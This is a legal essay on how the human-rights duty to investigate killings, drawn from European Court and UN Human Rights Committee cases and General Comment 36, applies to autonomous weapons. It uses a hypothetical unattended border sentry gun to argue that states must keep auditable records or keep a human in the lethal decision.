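# The duty to investigate killings as a design requirement for autonomous weapons and an argument for human control

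## What a state must find out when its agents kill

Human rights law obliges a state to investigate deaths that its agents may have caused unlawfully. Courts developed this duty in cases about police officers and soldiers, whom investigators can find and question. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets from sensor data without further human intervention, so when it kills there may be nobody to question about the shot. Some lawyers argue that the duty to investigate must therefore bind the state before anyone dies. In their view, the state must either build the weapon so that an outsider can later reconstruct its use of force or have a person make each lethal decision. Judging that argument requires knowing what an investigation must find out.

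Suppose a state guards part of its border with a fence and a row of sentry posts. Each post has cameras, a thermal sensor, a loudspeaker, a machine gun, and software that classifies whatever moves near the fence and can open fire on it. The country is at peace. At ten past two one night, a post fires and an unarmed man dies on the state's own side of the fence. No guard was watching the screen for that post, nobody pressed a button, and nobody saw the shot. A patrol finds the body at dawn. The man's sister, who lives in the nearest town, wants an explanation.

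### The right to life and the McCann case

The two most relevant treaties are the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. Under Article 6 of the Covenant, every human being has an inherent right to life, and a state may not take life arbitrarily. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) quotes this article as the starting point for any discussion of such weapons, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, interprets it in General Comment 36. Article 2 of the European Convention allows state agents to use force that kills only to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent a lawfully detained person from escaping, or to put down a riot or insurrection by lawful action. Even then, the force must be "no more than absolutely necessary". Keeping people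 from crossing a border is none of these purposes, so the state in the invented case would have to justify its shot as defence of life or as part of an arrest.

The right to life has two parts, these limits on killing and the duty to investigate, and a state can respect one while breaching the other. Neither treaty mentions investigations. Tan (2022), in *The duty to investigate in situations of armed conflict*, traces how the bodies that apply the treaties inferred the duty from a state's general obligation to secure rights, and dates the European version of the duty to a single judgment.

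That judgment is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1995). In March 1988 the authorities in Gibraltar expected the Provisional IRA to bomb a changing-of-the-guard ceremony. Soldiers of the Special Air Service (SAS), a British special forces unit, came to help the local police arrest three suspects. They were briefed to expect a car bomb that a suspect could set off by pressing a button, and that the suspects would probably press it if challenged. On 6 March a bomb-disposal adviser looked over the suspects' parked car from the outside, noticed that the aerial was out of place, and reported a suspect car bomb. The soldiers, however, were told that there was definitely a bomb. When the suspects made hand movements that looked like reaching for a detonator, four soldiers shot all three dead, hitting them with a total of 29 bullets. None of the three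 had a weapon or a detonator, and the car held no bomb.

The families complained, among other things, that the United Kingdom had not investigated properly. The Court reasoned that a ban on arbitrary killing by state agents would be ineffective in practice without a procedure for reviewing whether they had used lethal force lawfully. It read the duty to protect life together with Article 1, under which states must secure Convention rights to everyone within their jurisdiction, and concluded that this implies a duty to carry out "some form of effective official investigation" when people are killed by the use of force. Later judgments repeat this reasoning almost word for word.

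The United Kingdom won on this point because the Court thought the public inquest in Gibraltar was enough. The inquest had sat for nineteen days and heard seventy-nine witnesses, and the families' lawyers had cross-examined soldiers, police and planners. The United Kingdom lost on the other part of the right to life, by ten votes to nine. The soldiers had honestly believed their briefing, so the Court blamed the people who ran the operation instead. They had let the suspects into Gibraltar, made too little allowance for error in their intelligence, and passed on working guesses as certainties to soldiers trained to keep firing until the suspect was dead.

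The most useful point in *McCann* for anyone thinking about machines is that the fatal mistakes were made before the shooting, in what the planners assumed and how they passed it on. The Court could find these mistakes largely because the planners had testified at the inquest, whose transcript supplied most of the facts in the judgment. An inquiry limited to the four men who fired would have found only that they had acted honestly.

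Tan adds that the duty is needed in practice because the state often holds all the information about a killing, and the one person who could contradict it is dead. If the state will not reveal the facts, the family cannot prove anything, and the right has no practical effect.

### What makes an investigation effective

*McCann* left open what form an investigation should take. The European Court of Human Rights gave its fullest answer in *Hugh Jordan v. the United Kingdom* (2001). In 1992 a police sergeant in Northern Ireland shot dead an unarmed man, Pearse Jordan. Police and civilian witnesses disagreed about what happened, and it was unclear whether a vehicle blocked the sergeant's view, whether he shouted a warning, and whether Jordan was facing him or had already turned his back.

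The authorities must start the investigation themselves, without waiting for the family to complain. The investigators must be independent of the people involved, both formally and in practice. They must act promptly and thoroughly, taking reasonable steps to secure eyewitness accounts, forensic evidence and, where appropriate, an autopsy. The public must be able to scrutinise the investigation or its results to some degree, and the next of kin must be able to take part as far as their interests require. Above all, the investigation must be capable of showing whether the force was justified and of leading to the identification and punishment of those responsible.

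The Jordan investigation failed on most of these counts. Officers of the same police force had investigated their colleague, and supervision by an outside authority did not make the investigation independent. The prosecutor declined to prosecute and gave no reasons. The inquest opened more than two years after the death and was still unfinished more than eight years after it. The sergeant could not be compelled to attend and did not, so the coroner had only the records of two police interviews. The Court held that these were not a satisfactory way to assess his reliability or credibility. The father's civil claim for damages could not meet the state's duty either, because it depended on his initiative and could not identify or punish anyone.

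*Kelly and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2001) concerned a much larger operation, in which SAS soldiers shot nine men at Loughgall, at least three of them unarmed and one a civilian with no link to the IRA. The European Court of Human Rights set out the same criteria and raised similar factual questions: whether the soldiers could have given a warning, whether they had good reason to think they were in danger, and whether they shot wounded men whom they could have arrested. The families had relied on the Minnesota Protocol, a UN manual for investigating potentially unlawful deaths. The criteria in its current version, from 2016, are much the same: an investigation should be prompt, effective and thorough, independent and impartial, and transparent.

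Applied to the man at the fence, the criteria come down to four questions.

- What happened? Did he walk, run or crawl? Did the loudspeaker warn him, in a language he knew? Did he stop or raise his hands? When did the gun fire, and how many times?
- Why? What did the sensors register, how did the software classify it, and which setting allowed the gun to fire? Did the post work as its makers intended, or did it fail?
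- Was it justified? Did he threaten anyone's life, and would anything short of shooting him have been enough?
- Who answers for it? Who switched the post on, who chose its settings, who approved it for that place, and who left the screen unwatched?

The Court's formula does not include "why" as a separate question. It is separate here because, without an answer to it, nobody can determine from what the machine did whether the shot was justified. In judging a human shooter, the law considers what he honestly and with good reason believed, but a sentry post has no beliefs. A pathologist and a ballistics expert could probably answer much of the first question from the body and the cartridge cases. They could not tell whether the software had classified the man as an armed attacker or a branch as a rifle, or whether an engineer had set the firing threshold too low the week before.

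The requirement of independence plainly rules out an investigation by the border guard unit that runs the posts at the fence. But if only the manufacturer's engineers can read a post's memory, the investigators depend for their central evidence on people who may themselves have to answer for the death. The objection in *Jordan* was to police officers investigating police officers, and it seems no weaker here.

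Another rule from the 2001 cases may help the sister. When all or most of the facts are known only to the authorities, the European Court of Human Rights will draw strong presumptions of fact and may expect the state to provide a satisfactory and convincing explanation. A death in custody is the usual example. The Court refused to apply this rule to the shooting of Pearse Jordan, which had numerous eyewitnesses and was still the subject of civil proceedings and an inquest. A death in front of an unattended machine, when the state holds every record, seems more like a death in custody than like Jordan's shooting, though no judgment cited here decides the point.

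### A duty to try, and its limits

The duty to investigate is an obligation of means. A state must take the reasonable steps available to it, but it does not violate the right to life merely because those steps fail to uncover the truth. Similarly, a doctor must treat a patient with proper care, but she has done no wrong if the patient dies anyway. If she had guaranteed a cure, she would have an obligation of result, and the death alone would put her in breach. Any argument for a ban on autonomous weapons based on the duty to investigate must account for the fact that a state can fulfil that duty without finding the truth.

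A flaw in an investigation starts to matter when it undermines the investigation's ability to establish the cause of death or the person responsible. In *Jordan*, police officers had moved cars away from the scene, and nobody took the sergeant's gun until he handed it in at the end of the operation. The European Court of Human Rights found little substance in the complaints about either, because there were still plenty of eyewitnesses and satisfactory evidence of how many bullets he had fired.

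All this assumes there is evidence to secure. Investigators of a shooting on a busy road can question bystanders and a sergeant, but at the fence they have only a body, some cartridge cases and whatever the post stored. If the post overwrites its memory every hour, they can do everything right from dawn onwards and still never learn why the gun fired. They have met the standard if they are judged only by their own steps. It is a separate question whether the state had already gone wrong when it bought a post that erases its records, and the judges in the European cases on shootings by soldiers and police did not have to answer it.

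### When there is a war

Now suppose the fence runs between two states at war. Saxon explains that human rights law still applies alongside the law of war. The third question changes, because the law of war allows soldiers to kill enemy fighters who threaten nobody at that moment, but the duty to investigate remains. The leading authority is the European Court of Human Rights' 2011 judgment in *Al-Skeini and Others v. the United Kingdom*, about Iraqis killed, or allegedly killed, by British soldiers in and around occupied Basra in 2003. Coalition forces in the region suffered over a thousand violent attacks in thirteen months, and pathologists were scarce. The Court accepted that such conditions can delay an investigation or force investigators to use weaker methods. It said it would apply the duty realistically, but the state still had to take all reasonable steps.

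The Court barely relaxed the requirement of independence. The military police had their own chain of command, but the commanding officer of the unit involved generally decided whether to call in their investigators. The military chain of command could have an investigation closed, and the final report went back to the commanding officer. In one case, the first phase of the inquiry stopped unfinished, without the investigators having questioned the soldier who had fired. The inquiry resumed some nine months later, when there was a high risk that the evidence was unreliable. The Court found a breach in five of the six cases. In one of the five, a boy had drowned after soldiers allegedly beat him and forced him into the water. Even a court martial was too narrow there, because the state also had to examine the soldiers' instructions, training and supervision. For an autonomous weapon, the counterparts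 would be its settings, its testing and the orders governing its use.

A family can rely on the European Convention only if the dead person fell within the state's jurisdiction, and in wartime this is the main obstacle. In *Georgia v. Russia (II)* (2021), the Court held that Russia's military operations during the five days of active fighting in August 2008 fell outside its jurisdiction, because armies fighting for ground "in a context of chaos" control neither the area nor the people in it. In 2025 the Court took a different view of the fighting in Ukraine, finding that Russia's extensive, strategically planned attacks between 2014 and 2022 were wholly at odds with any notion of chaos.

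The European Court of Human Rights' *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) also dealt with flight MH17, the airliner that a Buk missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. According to Strasbourg Observers (2025), a blog about the Court, the Dutch complaint covered both the downing and Russia's failure to investigate or cooperate. The Court found breaches of both parts of the right to life. It held that the launch was not a lawful act of war and that Russia had carried out only "piecemeal inquiries" meant to show that it was not involved. The judgment is final because it came from the Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation (European Court of Human Rights, 2025).

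In October, the European Court of Human Rights reached an odder result in *Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025). The case concerned Stan Storimans, a Dutch photojournalist who died in an apparent missile strike on the Georgian town of Gori on 12 August 2008, the last day of active fighting. The Court kept to its earlier ruling that Russia lacked jurisdiction during the five days of active fighting, but held that Russia had failed to investigate his death effectively. A state may therefore be responsible for failing to investigate a strike even when the Court cannot hold it responsible for the strike itself.

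The facts of the case fit the four questions fairly well. A Dutch mission concluded from photographs that the weapon was an Iskander missile with cluster munitions, a type found only in Russia's arsenal. Russia replied that the Dutch data could not establish where the fragments came from, and its president blamed Georgia. When the applicants asked for news in October 2009, their inquiry went to a military investigation unit and apparently no further. Outsiders had established much of what happened, but it was up to Russia to find out who chose the target and on what information.

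### Who or what chose the target

The difficulty of the four questions depends a good deal on the kind of system that fired. Spagnolo (2017), in *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement*, sorts weapons by degree of human control, using the common labels "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop". Investigators would find it more useful to distinguish between remotely controlled weapons, decision-support systems and autonomous weapons.

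With a remotely controlled weapon, a person picks the target and triggers the attack from a distance. In 2016, Dallas police used a remotely controlled bomb-disposal robot to deliver an explosive that killed a man who was threatening public order. Although the robot looked novel, an investigator could treat its operator much as *Jordan* treats the sergeant.

A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. If the post at the fence had flagged the man as an armed intruder and a guard had then pressed a button to fire, investigators could interview the guard. If he had fired because of the flag, they would also need to find out why the post flagged the man.

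The post in the invented case is an autonomous weapon, and nobody selected this man as its target. People made earlier, more general choices about where to put the post and what it should count as a threat, and the investigator has to trace the shot back to those choices.

It can be hard to tell from the outside which kind of system a weapon is. Spagnolo describes the SGR-A1, a sentry robot that Samsung developed and South Korea used along its border with the North. It can issue spoken warnings and recognise gestures of surrender, such as a dropped weapon and raised hands, and by many reports it can fire a machine gun at an intruder who ignores the warnings. Some commentators think it could in principle fire without a human command; Samsung disputes this. A single gun might also run in one mode by day and another by night. So the investigator at the fence must first establish which mode the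 gun was in at ten past two and who had put it in that mode.

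## From the duty to investigate to a duty of design

The investigator at the fence can learn which mode the gun was in only if the post stored the setting or somebody remembers choosing it. When she arrives at dawn, it is too late to arrange for either. The argument is for a design duty, an obligation owed before any death to build or organise the use of force so that someone can later investigate it. It therefore has to show that the law reaches back to the day the state bought the post and switched it on. The argument goes like this:

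1. When its agents may have killed someone unlawfully, a state must carry out an investigation capable of showing whether the force was justified and who was responsible.
2. Human rights must be practical and effective, so a procedure that cannot work does not satisfy them.
3. A state therefore may not arrange its use of force in advance so that nobody can investigate it.
4. Some autonomous weapons leave too little evidence for an investigation to succeed.
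5. A state that wants to use such a weapon must therefore make it auditable, with records from which an outsider can reconstruct a particular use of force, or have a person take each lethal decision.

The first two steps are settled law under the European Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights derived the first from the second in *McCann*. The fourth step is a factual claim about machines that an engineer has to check for each system. It holds for a sentry post that overwrites its memory every hour but may not hold for one that keeps all its data. The third and fifth steps are inferences, and no judgment discussed here applies either to an autonomous weapon.

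The argument depends mostly on the third step. Without it, the state could answer that its investigators did all they could from dawn onwards, which is enough for an obligation of means. Under the third step, the state cannot rely on a shortage of evidence that it created itself, just as a man who gives away his savings the day before a debt falls due cannot plead that he has no money. Cases where the means of investigating had to exist before anything went wrong show how far judges have accepted this idea for investigations.

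### Masked police in Diyarbakır

On 29 March 2006, Tarık Ataykaya, a twenty-two-year-old who worked in a joinery in the Turkish city of Diyarbakır, closed the workshop with his colleagues because of a demonstration in the street. A tear-gas grenade struck him on the head and he died within minutes. Witnesses had seen police officers kneeling and firing towards people, but the officers wore balaclavas and nobody could identify the one who had fired the grenade.

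The prosecutor then tried to find the man through his equipment, asking the police who had carried grenade launchers that day. Their answer was three officers in June 2006 and twenty-three in April 2007. One of the original three testified that about 500 police and soldiers had used launchers, and that the special forces had fired 4,000 to 5,000 grenades. The cartridge that doctors took from Ataykaya's head bore no mark linking it to a particular launcher, and the police registers did not mention his death. In 2008 the prosecutor issued a search notice for an unknown person, valid until 2021.

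In *Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found breaches of both parts of the right to life. It held that the authorities had "deliberately created a situation of impunity". It also repeated a rule from earlier cases that masked officers should visibly display some distinctive sign, such as a warrant number. The sign keeps their names private but lets investigators find and question them later.

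That rule is the best support for the third step in any of these cases. The Court requires an officer to wear the number before he has done anything, so that an investigation can succeed. The fault in Diyarbakır lay partly in a choice that somebody made before the shot. The judges cited no evidence that commanders had masked their officers to frustrate prosecutors, so "deliberately" seems to describe the choice of masks and not the motive for it. If that reading is right, a state could not excuse buying a sentry post that does not retain its records by saying that it wanted to save money on storage.

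But the European Court of Human Rights expressly declined to decide whether balaclavas are compatible with the Convention in general, and it also relied on other failings in the investigation. The police had given the prosecutor vague answers. More than ten months passed before he questioned one of the officers who had used a launcher, and nobody commissioned an expert opinion on whether the officer had fired the grenade straight at people or high into the air. The closest thing in the case to a design flaw was the untraceable cartridge, which the judges recorded among the facts without criticising. A lawyer can therefore use the case to argue for a rule about what officers wear, but not to argue that states must buy traceable weapons.

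The comparison with a machine fails for a more basic reason. The number on an officer's uniform leads investigators to a man who can tell them what he saw and why he fired. If a sentry post had a number painted on it, they could find out which post had fired but not why. The Court has so far required only the number, but to make the post as easy to investigate as a numbered officer, the state would also have to make it record what it detected and why it fired.

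### Helmeted police in Munich

In *Hentschel and Stark v. Germany* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights considered alleged police violence after a football match in Munich in December 2007. Two supporters said that after police had held them in the stands and let them leave, officers hit one on the head with a truncheon, and pepper-sprayed the other in the face and struck his arm. The riot police wore helmets with a squad number on the back but nothing that identified individual officers. The men relied on the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment, which carries a duty to investigate with much the same criteria as the duty under the right to life.

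The Court could not establish that police officers had injured the two men, so it found no breach on that point. It did find that Germany had failed to investigate properly. The lack of individual numbers did not by itself make the investigation ineffective, but it could hamper the investigators from the outset, so they had to make particular efforts to compensate. They had interviewed around forty witnesses, including the squad leaders, but not all the officers deployed in the area. They had not looked for the paramedic who had allegedly treated one of the men, and they had seen only excerpts of the riot squads' video.

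This makes the third step much less absolute. If we follow *Hentschel*, a state may send out agents whom nobody can identify, provided that its investigators can and do compensate for this afterwards. A government could make the same argument for a weapon that keeps poor records, pointing to cameras on a nearby building or soldiers who were standing beside the gun as other sources of evidence.

Compensation is possible only when investigators have other evidence to use. In Munich they had other officers to question, hours of footage and a paramedic. At the fence they had nothing comparable, and the state knew they wouldn't when it left the screen unwatched. *Hentschel* therefore supports a design duty for weapons that fire where nobody is watching, but supports it much less for a gun that fires in front of a platoon. The Court also distinguished Munich from the earlier cases about masks because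 in those cases an officer had clearly caused the harm. Nobody doubts that the post killed the man at the fence, so his case is closer to Diyarbakır.

The squad's video is the nearest thing in either case to a machine's log. Somebody had deleted parts of it, and the German government did not clearly explain who or when. The timing of the deletions mattered to the European Court of Human Rights because the Munich police had known of the allegations from press reports since 15 December, six days after the match, and by 18 December were expecting an investigation. The Court also refused to treat the squads' own video officers, who had reviewed the full footage, as independent. These findings are good authority for a duty to preserve recordings once a complaint is likely and to hand them to outsiders, but the Court did not hold that the police had to film. A design duty requires the state to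 make a record before anyone knows it will be needed, and neither case imposes that requirement.

### Custody registers and reports of shootings

The law on detention does go that far. In *Kurt v. Turkey* (1998), a mother had last seen her son surrounded by soldiers in their village, and the authorities denied having held him. The European Court of Human Rights held that a state must record the date, time and place of every detention, the detainee's name, the reasons for holding him and the name of the person who detained him. The court reasoned that without such records, those responsible can conceal their involvement and escape accountability for what happens to him. The state must keep these records for every detainee, including the great majority who are released unharmed.

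The Court based the duty to record detentions on the right to liberty, under which the register is itself one of the safeguards against arbitrary detention. It has not extended that duty to individual uses of force. A lawyer could argue, with some force, that a state which must record why it locked a man up must surely record why it shot him. But the two cases differ in practice too. A detention lasts long enough for a clerk to record it, and the clerk writes down a reason that somebody has already put into words. The sentry post may classify and fire within seconds, and it produces no reason in words, so its designers have to decide beforehand which of its internal workings will count as the reason and store those.

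The UN's *Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms by Law Enforcement Officials* (1990) sets reporting rules for shootings. Officers who kill or injure someone must promptly report it to their superiors. Governments must set up a system for reporting every use of firearms, and officers must account for the weapons and ammunition they receive. After a death, a detailed report must go to the authorities responsible for administrative review and judicial control. If the Diyarbakır police had followed these rules, the prosecutor would have had a list of launchers, a count of grenades and a report of the death.

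The Basic Principles are not a treaty, though human rights lawyers and courts often rely on them. They support the third step because they show that governments have long accepted that a system for reporting shootings must exist before a shooting happens. They also assume that the officer knows what he did and can write it down. At the fence, the patrol commander would have to leave most of the form blank unless the post had stored some data.

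A duty of design is needed even if a state that cannot explain a death will lose in court. In the Diyarbakır case, a member of the security forces had undoubtedly fired the grenade, so the European Court of Human Rights required Turkey to show that the force was absolutely necessary. Turkey could not, and the Court awarded Ataykaya's father 65,000 euros for non-pecuniary damage. But the judges also wanted a new criminal investigation to identify whoever was responsible, more than eight years after a masked man had fired one grenade among thousands. Shifting the burden of proof can determine who pays compensation, but it cannot supply evidence that never existed, so the sister at the fence would still not know why the gun fired.

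### How far back the duty goes

The duty to protect life is another legal route to design requirements for weapons. When Ataykaya died, Turkish law had no specific rules on firing tear-gas grenades at demonstrations, and the European Court of Human Rights thought this had left officers free to take ill-considered initiatives. The Court extended the point to water cannon in *Case of Geylani and Others v. Türkiye* (2023). Domestic law must authorise the use of such weapons and set sufficient limits on it, with safeguards against arbitrariness, abuse of force and avoidable accidents. A state that put armed sentry posts on its border with no law governing them would probably fail this test even if no one had yet approached them.

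In *Ataykaya* the Court also quoted from a 2013 judgment, *İzci v. Turkey*, in which it had called for clearer rules, training, supervision and an effective review, after the event, of whether any force was necessary, proportionate and reasonable. Supporters of a design duty could argue that a proper law on sentry posts must provide for such a review after every shot, and that the posts must therefore keep the evidence it requires. They would then not need the third step. But these judgments concern rules and training for people, and the Court has not yet had to say what such a law must require of the weapon itself.

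Spagnolo also starts from the duty to protect life, and asks what it requires when police use autonomous weapons. His answer depends on how much control a person keeps. Where someone operates or supervises the weapon, he applies the test from the Court's 1998 judgment in *Osman v. the United Kingdom*, under which a state is responsible if it knew or ought to have known of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual. An operator who sees such a risk must stop the weapon, and the state must plan its operations and train its officers to keep lethal force to a minimum.

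Spagnolo suggests that when a machine has no human supervisor, the state may have a duty to prevent malfunctions, and so to monitor constantly whether its weapons work properly. He treats this as a matter of due diligence, the care a state must take to prevent violations of rights. He quotes the Holy See's warning, in a paper for a 2016 UN weapons conference, that people who use armed machines will be tempted to avoid responsibility by blaming a technical malfunction.

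Spagnolo then asks whether due diligence extends to the development of weapons. If it did, a state would have to scrutinise a weapon from its inception and work with manufacturers to prevent the development of machines liable to violate human rights. He finds this "far-reaching" because it would place a disproportionate burden on states across the whole field of arms transfers. But he has no doubt that a state must proactively review weapons already at its disposal. Human rights law contains no procedure for reviewing weapons, but he thinks a state may need to review new ones to ensure that its law on their use is accessible, predictable and protected against abuse.

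This is of limited help with evidence, because the review that Spagnolo describes is meant to catch machines that might kill the wrong person. A sentry post that works exactly as its makers intended but stores no records would pass. The third step or the argument from *İzci* is still needed to make the reviewer ask about records as well.

His distinction between manufacturing a weapon and holding one also leaves out procurement, when officials write a specification and sign a contract. A buyer can ask for a weapon that keeps its data for longer without supervising the factory. The worry about burdening the whole arms trade is a weak objection to one clause in a purchase order, and for most states that clause is probably their best chance to influence how the weapon is built.

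Spagnolo raises a further problem, privacy, which supporters of record-keeping tend to overlook. A post that stores everything its cameras record also stores the movements of everyone who lives near the fence. He cites the Court's surveillance judgments, which require clear and accessible rules on how a state collects, stores and destroys personal data. The state therefore cannot meet a design duty by keeping everything forever. It could even use privacy as a reason for wiping the memory every hour, but that excuse would be weak, because the post could keep the data from the minutes around a shot and discard the rest. The law would have to set these retention periods in advance.

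### Buying equipment and the right to life

The UK Supreme Court considered the purchase of military equipment itself in *Smith and another v Ministry of Defence* (2013). Roadside bombs had killed British soldiers travelling in Snatch Land Rovers in Iraq, including Private Hewett in 2005 and Private Ellis in 2006. Their families claimed that the ministry had violated the soldiers' right to life by failing to provide suitable protective equipment. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial, arguing among other things that judges should not decide such matters.

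A majority of the UK Supreme Court let the claims go to trial. It held that the right to life does not cover decisions about procurement, training and operations when they involve political judgement or policy, or what soldiers do or fail to do while actually engaging the enemy. Courts must decide claims that fall between these areas on their facts. Solomou (2013), in *Case Comment*, adds that the majority allowed the state a wide margin on high-level procurement decisions and doubted whether the families could prove a breach. Lord Mance and Lord Wilson would have struck out every claim, mainly because they thought the issues unsuitable for a court.

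Under this scheme, a government's choice to guard its border with machines instead of soldiers looks like policy, and a judge would probably leave it alone. The decision to overwrite the memory every hour seems to belong in the middle area, where the outcome depends on the facts, because an engineer or a purchasing officer may have made it in peacetime for no political reason. The state would have a better claim to its margin if a minister had compared two models and rejected the one with full records because it cost twice as much.

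*Smith* is an imperfect guide to the death at the fence, and the differences point in opposite directions. In *Smith*, an enemy killed the soldiers, and their families complained that the state had failed to protect them. At the fence, the state's own weapon killed someone, which gives a court more reason to look closely. But the UK Supreme Court was not dealing with the duty to investigate in *Smith*. It did remark that the adequacy of equipment is not immune from scrutiny under that duty, so an inquiry into the death at the fence could ask who bought the post and why it does not retain records. That remark is not a holding that buying the post was a violation.

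The European Court of Human Rights has also examined equipment in *Giuliani and Gaggio v. Italy* (2011), about a death at a G8 summit. It considered the weapons that Italy had issued to its police and found no violation on that point. These cases suggest that a court could review a state's choice of a weapon that keeps no records, and that the state would start with some latitude. The state should have less latitude the further the choice is from high policy and the cheaper the alternative was.

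### Records or a person

The state's choice in the fifth step, between an auditable weapon and a human decision, is less free than it seems because the two options are not fully independent.

A human decision does not by itself make a killing easy to investigate. A person fired the grenade that killed Tarık Ataykaya, but nothing connected him with the shot. If a guard at the fence had pressed a button at ten past two, investigators would need a duty log to find him and a record of what his screen had shown to test his story. He might lie, forget or refuse to answer. The sergeant who shot Pearse Jordan was known, but he never appeared at the inquest. So a state that chooses to have a human decide still has to keep records, at least of who decided, when, and on what information.

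An auditable weapon, by contrast, does not need a person at the moment of firing. A good enough record might let investigators reconstruct the shot and trace it back to the people who chose the settings. But someone has to be able to understand the record. Spagnolo cites evidence that experts gave to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2017. One wrote that decision-making algorithms can be too complex to describe in plain English, and that data can pass through so many levels of abstraction that nobody can determine the original input. Spagnolo asks whether a victim's relatives would accept an explanation made of probabilities, and concludes that a state can be transparent in this way and still leave nobody accountable. If the sister received a complete printout of the numbers inside the software, she would have everything the post had stored but would still lack an explanation.

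If a person makes the decision, he can explain in ordinary language why he thought the man was dangerous, and a court can punish him if he had no good reason. Spagnolo notes that nobody can punish a machine, and that critics object to prosecuting commanders or programmers instead, since those people may lack the guilty mind that criminal law requires. This is a serious reason to want a human decision, though it goes beyond what the duty to investigate demands. If a full and readable record proved that the post had mistaken a fallen branch for a rifle, and that everyone involved had taken proper care, the investigation would have succeeded even though nobody went to prison. Whether the law should allow weapons that can kill without anyone being to blame is a separate question.

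The fifth step would therefore be more accurate if it required records in every case and a human decision in some. A state has to keep enough evidence to reconstruct the shot, whether a person or software decided to fire. If the software is so opaque that no record of its workings could explain a particular killing, a person who can explain the decision has to make it, and the state has to record who that person was.

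## What General Comment 36 requires of autonomous weapons

None of the European judgments concerned a machine, so a lawyer has to extend their reasoning to apply them to a sentry post. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, from 2018, covers autonomous weapons directly in paragraph 65 and covers reporting, reviewing and investigating deaths in several other paragraphs. The Committee did not connect the two subjects, so supporters of a design duty have to argue for the connection themselves.

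### Paragraph 65, clause by clause

The paragraph begins with a duty that covers all weapons. States that deploy, use, sell or buy existing weapons, or that study, develop, acquire or adopt weapons, "must always consider their impact on the right to life". The Committee gives autonomous weapons as an example. Because these weapons lack human compassion and judgement, it believes their development raises difficult legal and ethical questions, "including questions relating to legal responsibility for their use". It concludes that, in war or peacetime, states should not develop such weapons and put them into operation "unless it has been established that their use conforms with article 6" and with other applicable international law.

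The duty to consider a weapon's effect applies when an engineer decides what a sentry post will store and when an official signs the contract to buy it, while the state can still prevent gaps in the records. But the state only has to consider the effect, not act on it. An official could note that the post erases its memory every hour, think it over and buy the post anyway, and it would be hard to show that he had breached this part of the paragraph.

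He would at least have had to think about the memory if a lack of evidence counts as an "impact on the right to life", which it probably does. The Committee calls the duty to investigate "an important element of the protection afforded to the right to life", so a weapon that leaves investigators without evidence weakens that protection even if it never shoots the wrong person.

The Committee comes closest to discussing investigation when it mentions legal responsibility, but it only raises a question, which could be about law or about evidence. Perhaps no crime covers the conduct of a commander who could not have foreseen what the machine would do. Or perhaps a crime does apply, but nobody can find out which commander set the firing threshold. Better records would solve only the problem of evidence.

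The final condition has the most force because it puts the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon. The weapon should stay out of service until someone has shown that its use would be lawful. The posts at the fence would have to meet the Committee's standard for policing in paragraph 12, which allows officials to use potentially lethal force only when it is strictly necessary to protect life or prevent serious injury from an imminent threat. Officials may not use such force even to stop an escaping prisoner who threatens nobody. The state would have to show that its posts can distinguish a person who is about to kill someone from one who is merely crossing.

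The Committee does not specify who must establish this, by what procedure or to what standard of proof, so a state could apparently clear its own weapon. Paragraph 14 is stricter about less-lethal weapons such as Tasers and rubber bullets. It says states should ensure that these weapons undergo "strict independent testing" and should monitor their effect on the right to life. Read literally, the general comment does not call for independent testing of autonomous weapons, even a machine gun that selects its own targets.

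According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3288th meeting* (2016), Committee member Olivier de Frouville argued that states must assess less-lethal weapons while designing and developing them. The final paragraph 14 includes the independent testing he also asked for, but it does not mention the design stage. He proposed assessing harm rather than evidence, but his proposal shows that the Committee's discussion included the idea of a duty that begins at the design stage.

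### Preparing for an investigation

Several other paragraphs oblige a state to prepare before anyone dies. Paragraph 13 deals with killings by law enforcement officials, including soldiers on police duty. The Committee lists measures it expects states to take to prevent arbitrary killings, among them "mandatory reporting, review and investigation of lethal incidents". It therefore treats the reporting system as a form of prevention, which means a state has to set the system up before a death occurs.

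Under paragraph 19, states must organise all their organs in a way that respects the right to life, and must set up by law adequate institutions and procedures for investigating and prosecuting potentially unlawful killings. The argument for a design duty depends on the claim that a state may not arrange its use of force so that nobody can investigate it, and this is the closest the Committee comes to making that claim. But the rule is about institutions, and a state could have an excellent homicide squad that lacks evidence because the state's sentry posts record nothing. A lawyer could argue that institutions left without evidence in this way are not "adequate", but the Committee does not draw that conclusion from the design of equipment.

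Paragraphs 15 and 21 cover private forces. A state that authorises a company to use potentially lethal force must ensure strict and effective monitoring and control. It must also continuously supervise private security firms to prevent, investigate and punish arbitrary killings. These rules would apply directly if the state had hired a contractor to run the posts at the fence. If its own border guards run them, the rules apply only by analogy, although it would be odd if a state had to supervise a contractor's weapons more closely than its own. A defence ministry would certainly cite the limit in paragraph 21 that the measures must not impose disproportionate burdens on the state.

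### After the shot

Paragraphs 27 and 28 set out the duty to investigate. It arises when a state knows or should know of a potentially unlawful death, or when someone's use of potentially lethal force created a serious risk of death, even if nobody died.

That addition makes the duty harder for a machine to meet. If the post fires at a man and misses, the state may have to investigate, but there will be no body to prompt anyone to save the data. A post that kept its records only after a patrol reported a death would be badly designed for this duty. The post would have to keep records of every shot, since an investigator may later want to examine them.

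Under paragraph 27, an investigation must aim to bring those responsible to justice and to draw lessons for changing practices and policies. It should normally be a criminal investigation and should examine the legal responsibility of superiors. Paragraph 28 repeats most of the criteria from *Jordan* and states a requirement that the European formula leaves implicit. The state must take appropriate measures to establish the truth, including "the reasons and legal basis for targeting certain individuals" and the procedures that its forces followed before, during and after the killing. The Committee therefore expects an investigation to pursue, as a question in its own right, why the post fired at this man.

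Under paragraph 28, the state should also give the sister at the fence the relevant details of the investigation and legal standing in it, and let her present new evidence. It should publish the findings, with redactions only where absolutely necessary to protect the public interest or the rights of people directly affected. Trade secrets are not listed as a reason for redaction, though a government might try to present a manufacturer's secrets as a matter of public interest.

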